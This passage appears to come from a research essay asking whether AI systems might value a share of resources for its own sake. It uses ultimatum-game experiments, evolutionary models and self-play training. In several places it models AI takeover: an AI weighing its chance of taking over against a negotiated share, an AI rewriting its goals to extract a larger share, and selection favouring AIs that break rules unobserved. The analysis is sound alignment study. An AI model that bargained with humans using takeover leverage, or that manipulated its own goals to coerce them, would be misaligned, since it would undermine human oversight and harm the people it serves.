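Here *α* is the player's envy weight, or how much they mind having less than the other player, and *β* is how much they mind having more. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Forethought's formula.) The model assumes that *β* is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than *α*.

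Suppose the proposer offers a share *s*, less than half, of a pie of size *R*. If the responder accepts, they get *sR* and end up (1 − 2*s*)*R* behind the proposer, so their utility is *R*[*s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*)]. If they reject, both players have nothing and the responder's utility is 0. The responder therefore rejects the offer when

*s* < *α* / (1 + 2*α*).

The size of the pie cancels out, so a responder with *α* = 1 insists on a third whether the pie is $10 or $10 million. The smallest share a responder will accept rises with *α* but never reaches one half, so even the most envious person accepts an equal split.

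People differ in how much they mind inequality. Fehr and Schmidt chose the following rough distribution to match the rejections in ultimatum experiments. The last column shows how much a responder who is behind must be able to take from the other player for it to be worth giving up a dollar.

| Proportion of people | *α* | Lowest share accepted | Loss to the other that is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
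| 30% | 0 | anything above zero | none is large enough |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% | $3.00 |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | $2.00 |
| 10% | 4 | 44% | $1.25 |

With responders like these, a generous offer is weak evidence of a generous proposer, because even a proposer who cares only about money should offer about a third. An offer of one third is accepted 90 percent of the time, so it earns the proposer 60 percent of the pie on average. An equal split earns 50 percent, and an offer of a quarter earns only 45 percent because four in ten responders reject it.

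The dictator game removes this incentive by taking away the responder's veto. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent of proposers gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half, and the rest gave something in between. So at least some people will give up money to avoid being too far ahead. But the results don't fit the formula well, since it predicts that anyone with *β* above 0.5 will give exactly half and anyone below 0.5 will give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the discomfort of being ahead may grow faster as the lead gets larger, which would make intermediate gifts the best choice for some people.

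### Do people insist on the same share when the stakes are high?

A rival model predicts that people become less insistent as the pie grows. Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, also assume that people care about their own payoff and about how it compares with what others get. ("ERC" stands for equity, reciprocity and competition.) In a simple version of their model, a player who receives a share *s* of a pie *R* has utility

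*U* = *aRs* − (*b*/2)(*s* − ½)².

The first term is the value of the money, and the second is a penalty for departing from an equal share. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each matters. The value of the money grows with the pie, but the penalty depends only on the share, so it is the same for receiving a tenth of $10 as for receiving a tenth of $10 million. If the responder rejects an offer, the model treats the result as equal, since both players have nothing, and gives it a utility of 0.

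A responder accepts an offer when the money is worth at least as much as the penalty. The table shows the lowest offer this responder would accept if *b* is 100 times *a*, and the lowest a Fehr-Schmidt responder with *α* = 1 would accept.

| Pie | Fehr-Schmidt share | Fehr-Schmidt amount | Bolton-Ockenfels share | Bolton-Ockenfels amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3.3 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 33% | 33 | 8.6% | 8.6 |
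| 1,000 | 33% | 333 | 1.2% | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 3,333 | 0.12% | 12.4 |

The two responders behave almost alike when the pie is 10 units but very differently when it is 1,000. The Bolton-Ockenfels responder will give up at most 12.5 units to avoid an unfair division, however large the pie, while the amount the Fehr-Schmidt responder will give up keeps growing with the pie.

For a long time, experiments seemed to support the view that people demand the same share whatever the stakes. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia, where she could afford to let players split a sum worth three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were about as willing to reject a given percentage as at low stakes, and proposers became slightly less selfish.

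These results are weaker than they look because proposers at high stakes made too few low offers to show whether responders would turn down 10 percent of a large sum. Fehr and Schmidt list 37 offers at Cameron's highest stakes, and only 5 percent, or about two, were below a fifth of the pie. In an American experiment with a pie of $100, one of 27 offers was that low.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed the experiment in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) to solve this problem. Their intuition was that many people would reject 1 percent of ten dollars, but very few would reject 1 percent of ten million. In villages in Northeast India, they varied the sum to be divided from 20 rupees to 20,000, roughly a year's income, and encouraged proposers to make low offers. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller percentage of it but more money. Responders were less likely to reject the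 same percentage when the stakes were higher, and at the highest stakes they rejected one offer out of 24.

This favours Bolton and Ockenfels' model over Fehr and Schmidt's, since a Fehr-Schmidt responder who turns down a tenth of 20 rupees should also turn down a tenth of 20,000. Oosterbeek and his coauthors likewise found lower rejection rates when there was more money to split. But there were only 24 offers at the highest stakes, so the true rejection rate there could be as high as about one in five. The responders were also poor enough that even a small part of a year's income would have been very useful to them, so we can't tell whether someone who already had everything they needed would be as willing to accept a small share.

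### When people accept unequal shares

People also care about how a division came about, which neither formula includes. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept one unit out of ten if chance chose the division or if the rules forced the proposer to be unfair. They also caution that researchers disagree about how to interpret some of these experiments. In one, participants accepted lower offers from a random device, but the results for offers chosen by the experimenter depended on how the experimenter asked for responses.

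Responders may also reject unequal offers because they want to teach the proposer a lesson. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) tested this with a version of the game in which the proposer never learned whether the responder had rejected an unequal offer. Responders still rejected many offers, but fewer than when the proposer would find out. So they seem to reject partly to teach the proposer a lesson and partly because they dislike unfairness.

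People's view of a fair share depends on what they think each player has earned. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants bid at auction for their roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and proposers then offered around a third of the pie instead of half. This makes sense if people want a return in proportion to what they put in. Someone motivated by fairness may therefore not want equal shares, and could think a very large or very small share is just.

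The first ultimatum study also included a more complicated game. One player sorted coloured chips into two piles and the other chose a pile. The first player's most profitable division gave them 18 and the second player 10. The second player could instead take the other pile, cutting the first player's payoff to 10 and their own to 9. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that anyone with *α* above one seventh would do this, which is 70 percent of people under the distribution above. Yet van Damme and colleagues note that behaviour was much closer to the selfish prediction here than in the ultimatum game, perhaps because players had to do some arithmetic to notice the unfairness.

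Competition can hide a concern for fairness. In a market experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers each offered a share of a sum of money to a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting the whole sum in all four countries studied. In another experiment, one proposer faced several competing responders, and by the fifth round 71 percent of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Fehr and Schmidt argue that no single player in these markets can bring about a fair result. If someone else will accept the unequal division anyway, refusing it only means losing the money. An observer of such markets might therefore think that nobody cares about fairness, when most of the traders do.

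Whether people insist on a substantial share also depends partly on their culture. In fifteen small societies, average offers ranged from 26 percent of the total among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. The most common Machiguenga offer was only 15 percent, and responders accepted nearly every offer. In interviews, they attributed their role in the game and the amount they received to luck.

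### Wanting to be ahead

An equal split satisfies someone who wants fairness but not someone who wants status, which means having more than others or ranking above them. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a person with a status motive has a negative *β* and gains utility from each extra dollar of lead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people clearly exist, but leave them out of the main model because including them would hardly change the results of the games it covers. A responder offered less than half would be behind, so only *α* affects their decision. Someone who wants to be equal and someone who wants to be ahead can therefore reject the same offers.

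In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at a school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half of their purchasing power to be richer than the people around them.

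A dislike of being behind would be enough to explain this preference, even though it looks like a desire for status. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the first world is worth 50 − 25*β* and the second 100 − 100*α*, in thousands of dollars. A person who doesn't care about being ahead (*β* = 0) chooses the first world if *α* is above 0.5. It would be more revealing to ask people to choose between the first world and one in which everyone earns $50,000. Someone who wants status would choose the first world, where they earn twice as much as everyone else, while someone who wants equality would choose equal incomes.

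Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) asked people to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. With their own income held fixed, participants much preferred equality to having less than the other person. Many also disliked having more, though not as strongly. This is good evidence that many people are not simply trying to get as far ahead as possible. Fehr and Schmidt rely heavily on these results.

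Comparisons with others also affect how satisfied people are with their lives. Clark and Oswald (1996) estimated expected earnings for about 10,000 British people based on their characteristics. Fehr and Schmidt report that, among workers with the same income, those with a higher expected wage were less satisfied with their jobs. Erzo Luttmer, in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), found that Americans with the same income reported less happiness when their neighbours earned more. A rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in the person's own income. Taken literally, this suggests that if everyone's income rose together, nobody would be much happier.

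Surveys that compare people's happiness with their neighbours' incomes don't establish that people care mostly about their share. A person's answer to a question about happiness doesn't show what they would risk to get more, and people who choose to live near richer neighbours may differ from those who don't. David Card and colleagues avoided the second problem in *Inequality at Work* (2012) by telling a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied, but those who earned more did not become more satisfied. If employees wanted status, those with higher salaries should have become more satisfied, so the result fits a dislike of being behind better than a desire for status.

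In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested whether people would pay to make others poorer. Participants first acquired different amounts of money, partly through betting. They could then spend their own money to destroy one another's, at a price of 2 to 25 percent of the amount destroyed. Most did, and richer participants lost more.

This could again be a wish to catch up rather than to be ahead. In a two-person version, someone with less money who pays 25 cents to burn a dollar of the other person's money narrows the gap by 75 cents. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this is worthwhile if *α* is above one third. Someone who already has more money can gain from burning only if *β* is negative, meaning that they like being ahead, because burning widens the gap. Burning by the richer person is therefore better evidence of a status motive,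 provided that it isn't revenge or a way to pre-empt an attack.

Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh came closer to isolating this motive in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). They gave two players money and let each destroy some of the other's at the same time. When the players had no reason to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions. Neither player was trying to catch up with someone richer, so fairness is not an obvious explanation. But even this experiment doesn't prove that people enjoy being ahead, because a player who expected to lose money might have destroyed some of the other's to stay level, and some players may have just been curious.

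Money burning could also reveal a share-based preference, but the pattern would differ from envy. Suppose an agent cares about its share of the money that remains, and burning a dollar of someone else's money costs it 25 cents. Burning then raises its share only if it already holds more than 20 percent of the money. Such an agent becomes more destructive as it gets richer, while an envious person stops burning once they have caught up. An agent that measures its share against the original total never burns anything, because the cost of burning lowers its share.

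### Three curves

The three motives differ most once a player has more than an equal share. In the Fehr-Schmidt model with two players, utility rises quickly until the player has half the money, because each extra unit adds to the player's payoff and also narrows the gap. Above half, utility rises more slowly if *β* is below 0.5, is flat if *β* is exactly 0.5, and falls if *β* is higher. Güth and Kocher report that a few responders reject offers of more than half, and *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) examines such cases from a video experiment in China.

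A player who wants status gains from getting more than half. If they care about the size of their lead, their utility rises until they have everything. If they care only about their rank, it jumps when they overtake the other player and is flat after that. An AI with steep utility has neither a kink nor a jump at one half. If it values a share *s* at *s*², it gains more from going from 90 to 100 percent than from going from 0 to 40 percent.

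To compare the motives by the standard applied earlier to AIs, suppose the players' utility functions also determine how they gamble. Each player can accept a guaranteed share or try to take everything. If the attempt fails, the other player gets everything. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each player would accept instead of trying to take everything.

| Motive | 10% chance of winning | 50% chance | 90% chance |
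|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, mild dislike of being ahead (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.25) | 6% | 29% | 65% |
| Fairness, strong dislike of being ahead (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.6) | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Status, size of lead (*α* = 1, *β* = −0.5) | 8% | 42% | 88% |
| Status, rank only | just over half | just over half | just over half |
| Steep utility, *s*² | 32% | 71% | 95% |

Someone who strongly dislikes being ahead would accept an equal split even if they were certain to win, because having everything is worth 0.4 of the pie to them and having half is worth 0.5. Someone who mildly dislikes it would ask for more than half only if they were very likely to win. Both would be far easier to bargain with than the AI, but a small share wouldn't satisfy them either. To the person with the mild dislike, getting 1 percent of the pie is worth less than 2 percent as much as getting all of it. We would therefore learn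 more about an AI's motives by offering it half of all resources than by offering it 1 percent.

With two players, a rank-seeker won't accept 49 percent even when they are very unlikely to win, but 51 percent is enough to satisfy them. With a hundred players, they could come first with 2 percent, as long as nobody else had more. An agent that cares about its share of everything would get very little from 2 percent, so status and share-based utility can require completely different divisions when there are many parties.

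These curves come from games with small pies, and they may change shape as the pie grows. In the Bolton-Ockenfels example with *b* at 100 times *a*, a player who could freely divide a pie of 10 would keep 60 percent, but would keep all of any pie of 50 or more because the penalty for unfairness no longer outweighs the money. Someone who seems fair-minded in a laboratory might therefore want everything when the stakes are high enough. They would also accept a tiny share if the alternative were nothing.

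Very large totals could reverse this again. The formula assumes that each additional unit of money is worth as much as the last, but a person can use only so much. Suppose that no amount of money can add more than 1 to someone's utility, and that receiving nothing while the other player gets the whole pie carries a fairness penalty of 2.25. Once even a small share of the pie provides all the money they could use, the Bolton-Ockenfels penalty would lead them to reject anything below about 17 percent, however much larger the pie became. The same person could therefore accept almost any share of a year's income and reject 1 percent of the galaxies. The Indian experiment can't rule this out, because its participants were far from having all the money they could use.

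Asking people about enormous totals wouldn't settle the question either. People give up nothing by turning down an imaginary galaxy on principle, and few have any idea what they would do with one. Respondents might answer as they think a fair person should, or they might treat any huge number as "a lot" and ignore the difference between 1 percent and 50 percent.

An ultimatum game with real payments wouldn't isolate a share-based preference, however large the stakes. If the total grows while the responder's amount stays the same, the extra money always goes to the proposer. A responder who objects might care about their share of the total or might only mind that the proposer is getting richer. To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to add money that neither player receives. Someone who cares only about fairness or status has no reason to object to that money.

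## Arguments about where such preferences could come from

An AI system might copy people's attitudes to fairness and status, or it might come to value its share of resources for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Most arguments for the second possibility come from philosophy, evolutionary theory and economics, and few were written with this preference in mind.

### What is possible and what is likely

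Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. An agent could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more skilful wouldn't by itself change what it wants. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system, which can't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to an agent that wants a large share of resources.

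Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent might not give up such a preference even if it is unreasonable, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. So even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a superintelligent AI might ignore them.

The thesis also gives no reason to expect that an AI would care about fairness or status. Bostrom points out that intelligent aliens from a social species might well resent free riders and worry about their reputations, because evolution would have shaped them as it shaped us. An artificial mind need not care about free riders or its reputation. It might therefore reject the equal split that would satisfy many people, or have no interest in coming first.

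But the thesis is only about what is possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For every possible agent that would rather gamble on taking everything than accept a tenth, another with the opposite desires would rather accept the tenth. To say which is more likely, we need to know how AIs get their goals. Gallow also thinks it is a fair objection that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a random goal.

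### Copying people

Bostrom suggests that we could sometimes predict an AI's motives from those of the person it copies. His example is a detailed emulation of a human brain, but a similar argument applies to language models, which learn from human writing. People write about colleagues who earn more than they do, siblings who got the bigger room and rivals they want to beat. To predict such writing well, a model has to anticipate what an envious or ambitious person would say next. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. When the trained model makes its own choices, it may value its share of resources much as people do.

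A language model that learns to predict a motive does not necessarily acquire it. The same model can continue a jealous king's speech or a saint's, and this ability doesn't determine which of them its own choices will resemble. Bostrom warns that even a brain emulation's goals could become corrupted during copying or later enhancement, and a language model starts out much less like a person than an emulation does.

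If a model copies people's motives, it will probably want what most people want, so an equal split of resources or a narrow lead would often satisfy it. Human writing also describes conquerors who want the whole world, but often as a warning.

Training on people's judgements could make a model more fair-minded than those people are, because it would copy what they approve of rather than what they do. Someone who would keep most of the money in an experiment may still give a higher rating to an answer that recommends an even split.

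An AI that learns to imitate people could come to care, as an end in itself, about how its holdings compare with those of others. Imitation is less likely to make it want a large share of all attainable resources, including those that nobody owns. People rarely show such a desire, and they have never had to make choices about resources on the scale of a galaxy.

### Goals that add up

An AI that only wants a large amount of something can act as if it valued its share of resources. The paperclip maker described earlier is one example. The same is true of any goal whose total value is the sum of the value produced in each place, such as making as many copies of a statue as possible when every galaxy has room for equally many.

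An AI's utility can rise steeply with its share of resources only if that utility stays linear up to the scale of galaxies, which training with small stakes can't ensure. For example, an AI that seems to value its thousandth statue as much as its first might value the billionth much less.

Even if the AI's utility is linear in resources at every scale, it has no final preference for a share of them. It would trade its share for a smaller share of a much larger total if that left it with more. A linear goal also can't explain utility that rises more steeply than a straight line, such as that of an AI that has an even chance of takeover but refuses any deal that gives it less than 71 percent of resources.

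### Scores measured against the maximum

Developers might teach an AI to value shares by accident. Suppose they train an agent on two levels of a game, one with 10 coins and the other with 1,000. If they reward it for each coin, the larger level will dominate its training, so they might instead reward it for the fraction of the coins it collects. This reward is *r*/*R*, the formula for a proportional share. An agent that came to want this reward for its own sake would have a final share-based preference.

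However, the agent can do equally well by wanting coins. Within a single level the total is fixed, so an agent that wants coins would make the same moves and earn the same rewards as one that wants a high fraction, and training would favour neither. The scoring does affect the agent's skills, though not which of the two it wants, because going from 5 coins to 6 on the small level now counts as much as going from 500 to 600 on the large one.

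The agent can learn to want the fraction itself only if its choices affect the total. For example, it might get to choose between a small level, where it expects to collect 6 of the 10 coins, and a large one, where it expects to collect 60 of the 1,000. An agent that wants coins would pick the large level, while one that wants a high fraction would pick the small one. The agent might also be able to destroy coins that it can't reach. If the program counts the available coins at the end of the level rather than at the start, this would raise the agent's score, so it could learn to shrink the total.

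Rewarding a coding agent for the fraction of tests its program passes gives a linear utility function, but a pass mark could make it much steeper. If the task counts as solved only when the program passes every test, passing 90 percent of them earns nothing. An agent trained this way could learn to risk a partial success for a chance of a complete one.

Of the ways an AI might come to value shares, this one leads most directly to a final preference for them. But the shares here are of coins or tests. An agent that wants to pass every test may have learned to finish its work, which is very different from wanting all the galaxies.

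### Outdoing a few rivals

An animal's genes spread if it does better than its competitors, which it can do by harming them. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, calls behaviour spiteful if an animal harms itself to harm another more. It cites Verner's suggestion that some animals may defend territories larger than would otherwise be best for them, because shutting others out gives them an advantage. Such an animal would seem to want land for its own sake.

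This kind of behaviour pays best when there are few competitors. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a mutant that does something different can't do better than the animals that follow it. The original theory assumed an infinite population, and Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite ones. In a finite population of *n* agents, we can measure an agent's relative success by subtracting the average payoff of the other *n* − 1 agents from its own. Suppose it pays a cost *c* to destroy an amount *h* of one rival's payoff. Its own payoff falls by *c* and the others' average falls by *h*/(*n* − 1), so it comes out ahead if

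*h* / (*n* − 1) > *c*.

With two agents, giving up one unit of payoff is worthwhile if it destroys more than one unit of the rival's. With 11 agents, the attack has to destroy more than ten units, and with 1,001 it has to destroy more than a thousand. The incentive weakens because the attack harms only one competitor, while all the others gain on the attacker without giving anything up. It doesn't weaken if the attack hurts every rival equally, because if each loses *h*, their average falls by *h* however many there are. Ruining something that all of them depend on can therefore be worthwhile even in a large population.

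*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's idea to a choice between sharing and fighting. Players meet in pairs to divide a prize. Chance determines the proposed division, and if a player rejects it, the pair may have to fight for the whole prize. Each then decides how much to spend on the fight, and spending more improves the chance of winning. The table shows the results when both sides are equally strong.

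| Players in the population | Smallest share a player accepts | Average gain from a fight, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% |
| 100 | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Self-interested players | 25% | 25% |

Self-interested players accept any offer that is at least as good as a fight. When the population has only two players, each uses up half the value of the prize in fighting and gains nothing on average. A self-interested player would therefore accept 49 percent of the prize. A player who follows the evolutionarily stable strategy would rather fight, because fighting leaves them 49 percent of the prize worse off than accepting would, but leaves their rival 51 percent worse off.

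Strength also affects what players accept. If one side is twice as strong as the other and there are four players, the stronger side accepts no less than 52 percent. A self-interested player of the same strength would accept 44 percent, so an even split would prevent conflict between self-interested players but not between players with these preferences.

Konrad and Morath write about governments, which might adopt the decision rules of more successful ones. Companies could likewise copy the AI systems that do best and drop the rest. Some researchers argue that natural selection will therefore make AIs selfish, meaning that they act in ways that help their own kind spread at the expense of others. A system willing to break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that always obeys, so it may earn its owners more. Competition could also push companies to supervise their systems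 less. New generations of AI also appear much faster than those of animals.

But a system can spread in this way without caring what its rivals have. If thousands of AI products compete for customers, a system does best by being useful, and spending its owner's money to sabotage one competitor would mostly help the other competitors. Relative success matters much more when two agents face each other in a tournament or a few companies' systems compete for the same contracts. Developers also decide which systems to keep, and they can reject one that wins by sabotage.

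Selection also acts on agents' behavior, regardless of the desires behind it. Konrad and Morath's players inherit a rule about when to fight, and many different desires could produce that rule. If an AI developed a final preference in this way, it would probably be about how its payoff compares with its rivals'. Such an AI would object to a rival claiming an empty galaxy but not to the galaxy's existence, so its preference would be closer to envy or status-seeking than to valuing a share of everything attainable.

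### Being known to want a lot

Wanting something that isn't in your interest can be useful if other people know that you want it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007). An agent with a slightly distorted view of its interests makes slightly worse choices, but it loses very little as long as those choices are close to the best ones. If others treat it differently because of the distortion, it can gain more than it loses.

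Their main example is optimism. Two players choose how much to invest, and each player's investment lowers the return for both. An optimist overestimates the return and invests too much, which leads the other player to invest less. Suppose that a player's own investment lowers their return twice as much as an equal investment by the other player, and that two realists would each earn 100. If one of them instead overestimates the basic return by about 5 percent, that player earns 100.4 and the realist earns 96.5. Optimism therefore spreads, and the population settles at this level of optimism even though everyone then earns only 97.

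Heifetz and colleagues cite other models in which envy, spite or a desire for status survives. Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proves that some amount of almost any distortion is beneficial in almost every game. The result gives little reason to expect a desire for large shares in particular. Players may do better by being more or less aggressive, depending on the game, so evolution could favour caring about others as easily as wanting to beat them.

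Bargaining gives an AI a more specific reason to want a large share. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own final goals so that others can trust its promises, if they can check the change. An AI could also change its goals to make its demands more convincing. Suppose an AI has linear utility and a 10 percent chance of taking over, so it would settle for a tenth of all resources. If it visibly changes its utility to *s*², people have to offer it 32 percent. By its original standards, the AI loses little by changing. If people refuse and it attacks, its expected share is still a tenth, the same as it would have settled for before.

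Utility that rises steeply with its share of resources does not help an AI that has no chance of taking over. Such an AI would have to want to refuse small shares, as people do in the ultimatum game.

Commitments like these stop working when too many agents make them. In a simple model, agents meet in pairs to divide a prize, and some visibly refuse anything below 60 percent. A flexible agent accepts 40 percent when it meets a committed one, two flexible agents split the prize equally, and two committed agents get nothing. If more successful types spread, a fifth of the agents end up committed, and both types average 48 percent. If the commitment is to 90 percent, four fifths end up committed, and the average falls to 18 percent. Both averages are below the 50 percent that every agent would get if none could commit.

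The other agents also have to know about the commitment. Suppose they give in to a commitment they notice but otherwise hold out for half. Committing to 60 percent is then worthwhile only if they notice more than five times out of six. *What to maximize if you must* shows that distorted preferences can still survive when others observe them imperfectly, but an AI would do best to fake the commitment and stay flexible. Its rivals would therefore want proof, and a neural network's goal is much harder to read than a contract.

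An AI that rewrote its goals in this way would have a final preference for a large share. But an AI has little reason to rewrite its goals if it can bind itself by other means, such as handing the negotiation to a simple program that can't accept less.

### When resources are worth more together

Resources can be worth more together than separately. Bostrom describes an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future. The last bit of computing power it needs to become the first could be worth more to the agent than everything it had before.

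Suppose an AI wants to build a machine that takes 60 percent of all resources and is useless until it is finished. The AI would risk any smaller share for even a slight chance of getting enough, so people would have to offer it 60 percent no matter how weak the AI was.

Most advantages of size stop growing long before a project uses all available resources. Half a factory may be useless, but once an AI has a whole one, a second factory is worth about as much as the first. If an efficient factory takes 1 percent of all resources, the AI's utility is roughly linear above that point, and with a 10 percent chance of takeover it would accept about a tenth of the total instead of making the attempt. Increasing returns make its utility steep all the way up only if the most efficient project would use nearly everything the AI could obtain. This could be true of the computer chips in one country,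 but it is less plausible for galaxies, because parts of a project that are millions of light years apart can hardly work together.

These preferences are also for an absolute amount of resources. If total resources grew tenfold, the machine would need only 6 percent of them and the AI would be satisfied with that, whereas an agent that valued its share would still want 60 percent.

### Staying safe from rivals

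Bostrom argues that an AI could have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run, because it could use the extra for backups and defences. This reason would apply even if the AI had no social life and so lacked common human motives for pursuing wealth, such as gaining status, friends and influence. If the AI has rivals, the amount it needs for defence depends on how much they have. Its share of resources is then useful to it even if its final goal has nothing to do with shares.

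How steeply this makes its utility rise depends on how much greater strength improves the chance of winning a fight. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, an AI with 40 percent of the strength wins 40 percent of the time. But if each side's chance is proportional to the fifth power of its strength, the same AI wins only 12 percent of the time. It would win 88 percent of the time with 60 percent of the strength and 99 percent of the time with 70. Like someone who wants to be first, an AI that cared only about surviving such a fight would take large risks to get past 50 percent but only very small ones to get from 70 to 100 percent.

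The motive to seek resources for protection against rivals weakens if defence takes few resources, since an AI with a tenth of the total could then hold out against rivals with the rest. The motive disappears if there are no rivals, whereas an AI that valued its share for its own sake would still want resources after its last rival had disarmed.

Even when resources would make an AI more secure, it may not be rational to pursue them. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly should go straight to the shop, because hoarding resources first would delay the milk. An AI that arms itself could also provoke the attack it fears.

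Gallow tests the general argument by assuming that an AI's desires are random. He finds that such an AI would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. The tendency to leave less to chance, if anything, favours a guaranteed share over a gamble on everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a different conclusion about resources with a model in which extra options never do harm. Gallow objects that considering more options takes time and that having more than others can cause resentment.

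His result is about an AI whose goals we know nothing about. If we know that an AI has long-term plans and dangerous neighbours, we have much more reason to expect it to care about its relative power. It would care about that power as a means to an end, so a credible guarantee of its safety should satisfy it.

### The best projects come first

The main argument against steep utility is that agents run out of good things to do with their resources. Suppose an AI has a thousand possible projects, each of which needs a thousandth of all resources. The best is worth 1, the second best a half, the third best a third, and so on. All of them together are worth about 7.5, and the best ten about 2.9. With 1 percent of the resources, the AI can carry out those ten and get 39 percent of the possible value. With 10 percent, it gets 69 percent.

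The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. If an AI can do its projects in any order, it will start with the best, so the next project is never better than the one before. Its utility is therefore concave in resources, or linear if all the projects are equally good. It can be convex only if the projects make one another more valuable or are very large, like the machine that needs 60 percent of all resources.

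An AI with concave utility might still acquire resources indefinitely, like the one that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use the rest of the cosmos for computers that work out how best to run the planet, and then for ever stronger defences around it, especially since resources would become steadily easier to acquire. Such an AI would spread across the universe but have little reason to risk its planet to gain another galaxy.

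How quickly an AI runs out of good projects depends on its goals. An AI that wants only paperclips can repeat one project without limit, while an AI with many different wants can start with those that need the fewest resources. If training tends to produce a mix of wants, concave utility is more likely, even if one of those wants is insatiable.

None of this applies to an AI that values a large share of resources as an end in itself. It doesn't need a use for the resources, so running out of projects wouldn't matter to it.

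### What training rewards and what an AI learns to want

Training that rewards fractions or relative success would make an AI value them only if the AI came to want what its training rewarded. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, but many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that scores higher in a game for collecting a larger fraction of the coins might come to want to collect a high fraction, collect as many coins as possible, finish the level or simply move towards shiny things. Its score may be the same in each case as long as the levels resemble those it trained on.

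Human evolution shows how much an agent's preferences can differ from what selection rewards. Genes have competed for shares of the gene pool for billions of years, and a gene that doesn't keep its share eventually disappears. But few people care what fraction of the next generation's genes will be theirs. They want food, sex, company and the good opinion of their neighbours, all of which helped their ancestors to have children. Some also want to outrank others, but people often settle for half of what is at stake.

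An AI agent could also learn to value its share even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. If every level in its training had exactly 100 coins, wanting 100 coins and wanting all the coins would earn the same reward. The difference would appear only when the agent reached a level with 1,000 coins and either stopped at 100 or kept going. An agent that always had to stay ahead of its rivals to succeed might also come to want the lead for its own sake, even after it stopped being useful. Which goal an agent learns probably depends on how it is built and what it meets in training, so we have to train agents to find out.

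## What happens when agents are trained by competition

Agents that learn only from rewards in a simulated world aren't trained on human writing, so they can't have copied envy or ambition from it. This makes them the cleanest test of whether competition alone can make an AI care about its share of resources. These agents learn to attack their rivals, but it is harder to tell whether they want a rival to have less or only want the resources it would otherwise take.

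### Reward and relative reward

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. In self-play, an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself, so they improve as it does. The reward can be the agent's own score or a relative reward, which depends on how the agent does compared with others.

Suppose two agents have a short time to pick from an orchard with ten apples. One can pick alongside its rival or spend part of the time chasing the rival away.

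| Choice | Agent picks | Rival picks | Own score | Own score minus rival's | Share of all ten apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick alongside the rival | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Chase the rival away | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The agent learns to pick when it is trained on its own score, but it learns to chase when it is trained on relative reward, which is its score minus the rival's. Relative reward also differs from rewarding the agent for its share of everything attainable, because chasing lowers that share.

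OpenAI used relative reward to train a system that plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the designers subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. If one enemy earned 5 points, every hero on the other side lost 1. The designers also used a setting called "team spirit" to control how much teammates shared their rewards, from not at all to an equal split among the five.

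Comparing agents doesn't encourage sabotage unless they can affect one another's scores. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) run several copies of the same game and subtract from each attempt's score the average score of the other attempts. Schaffer's theory of relative success uses the same subtraction, but here the attempts take place in separate copies of the game, so none can do better by lowering another's score.

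### Why winning doesn't reveal what an agent wants

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two players divide a fixed total of *T* points and the agent gets *r* of them. Its lead is then

*r* − (*T* − *r*) = 2*r* − *T*,

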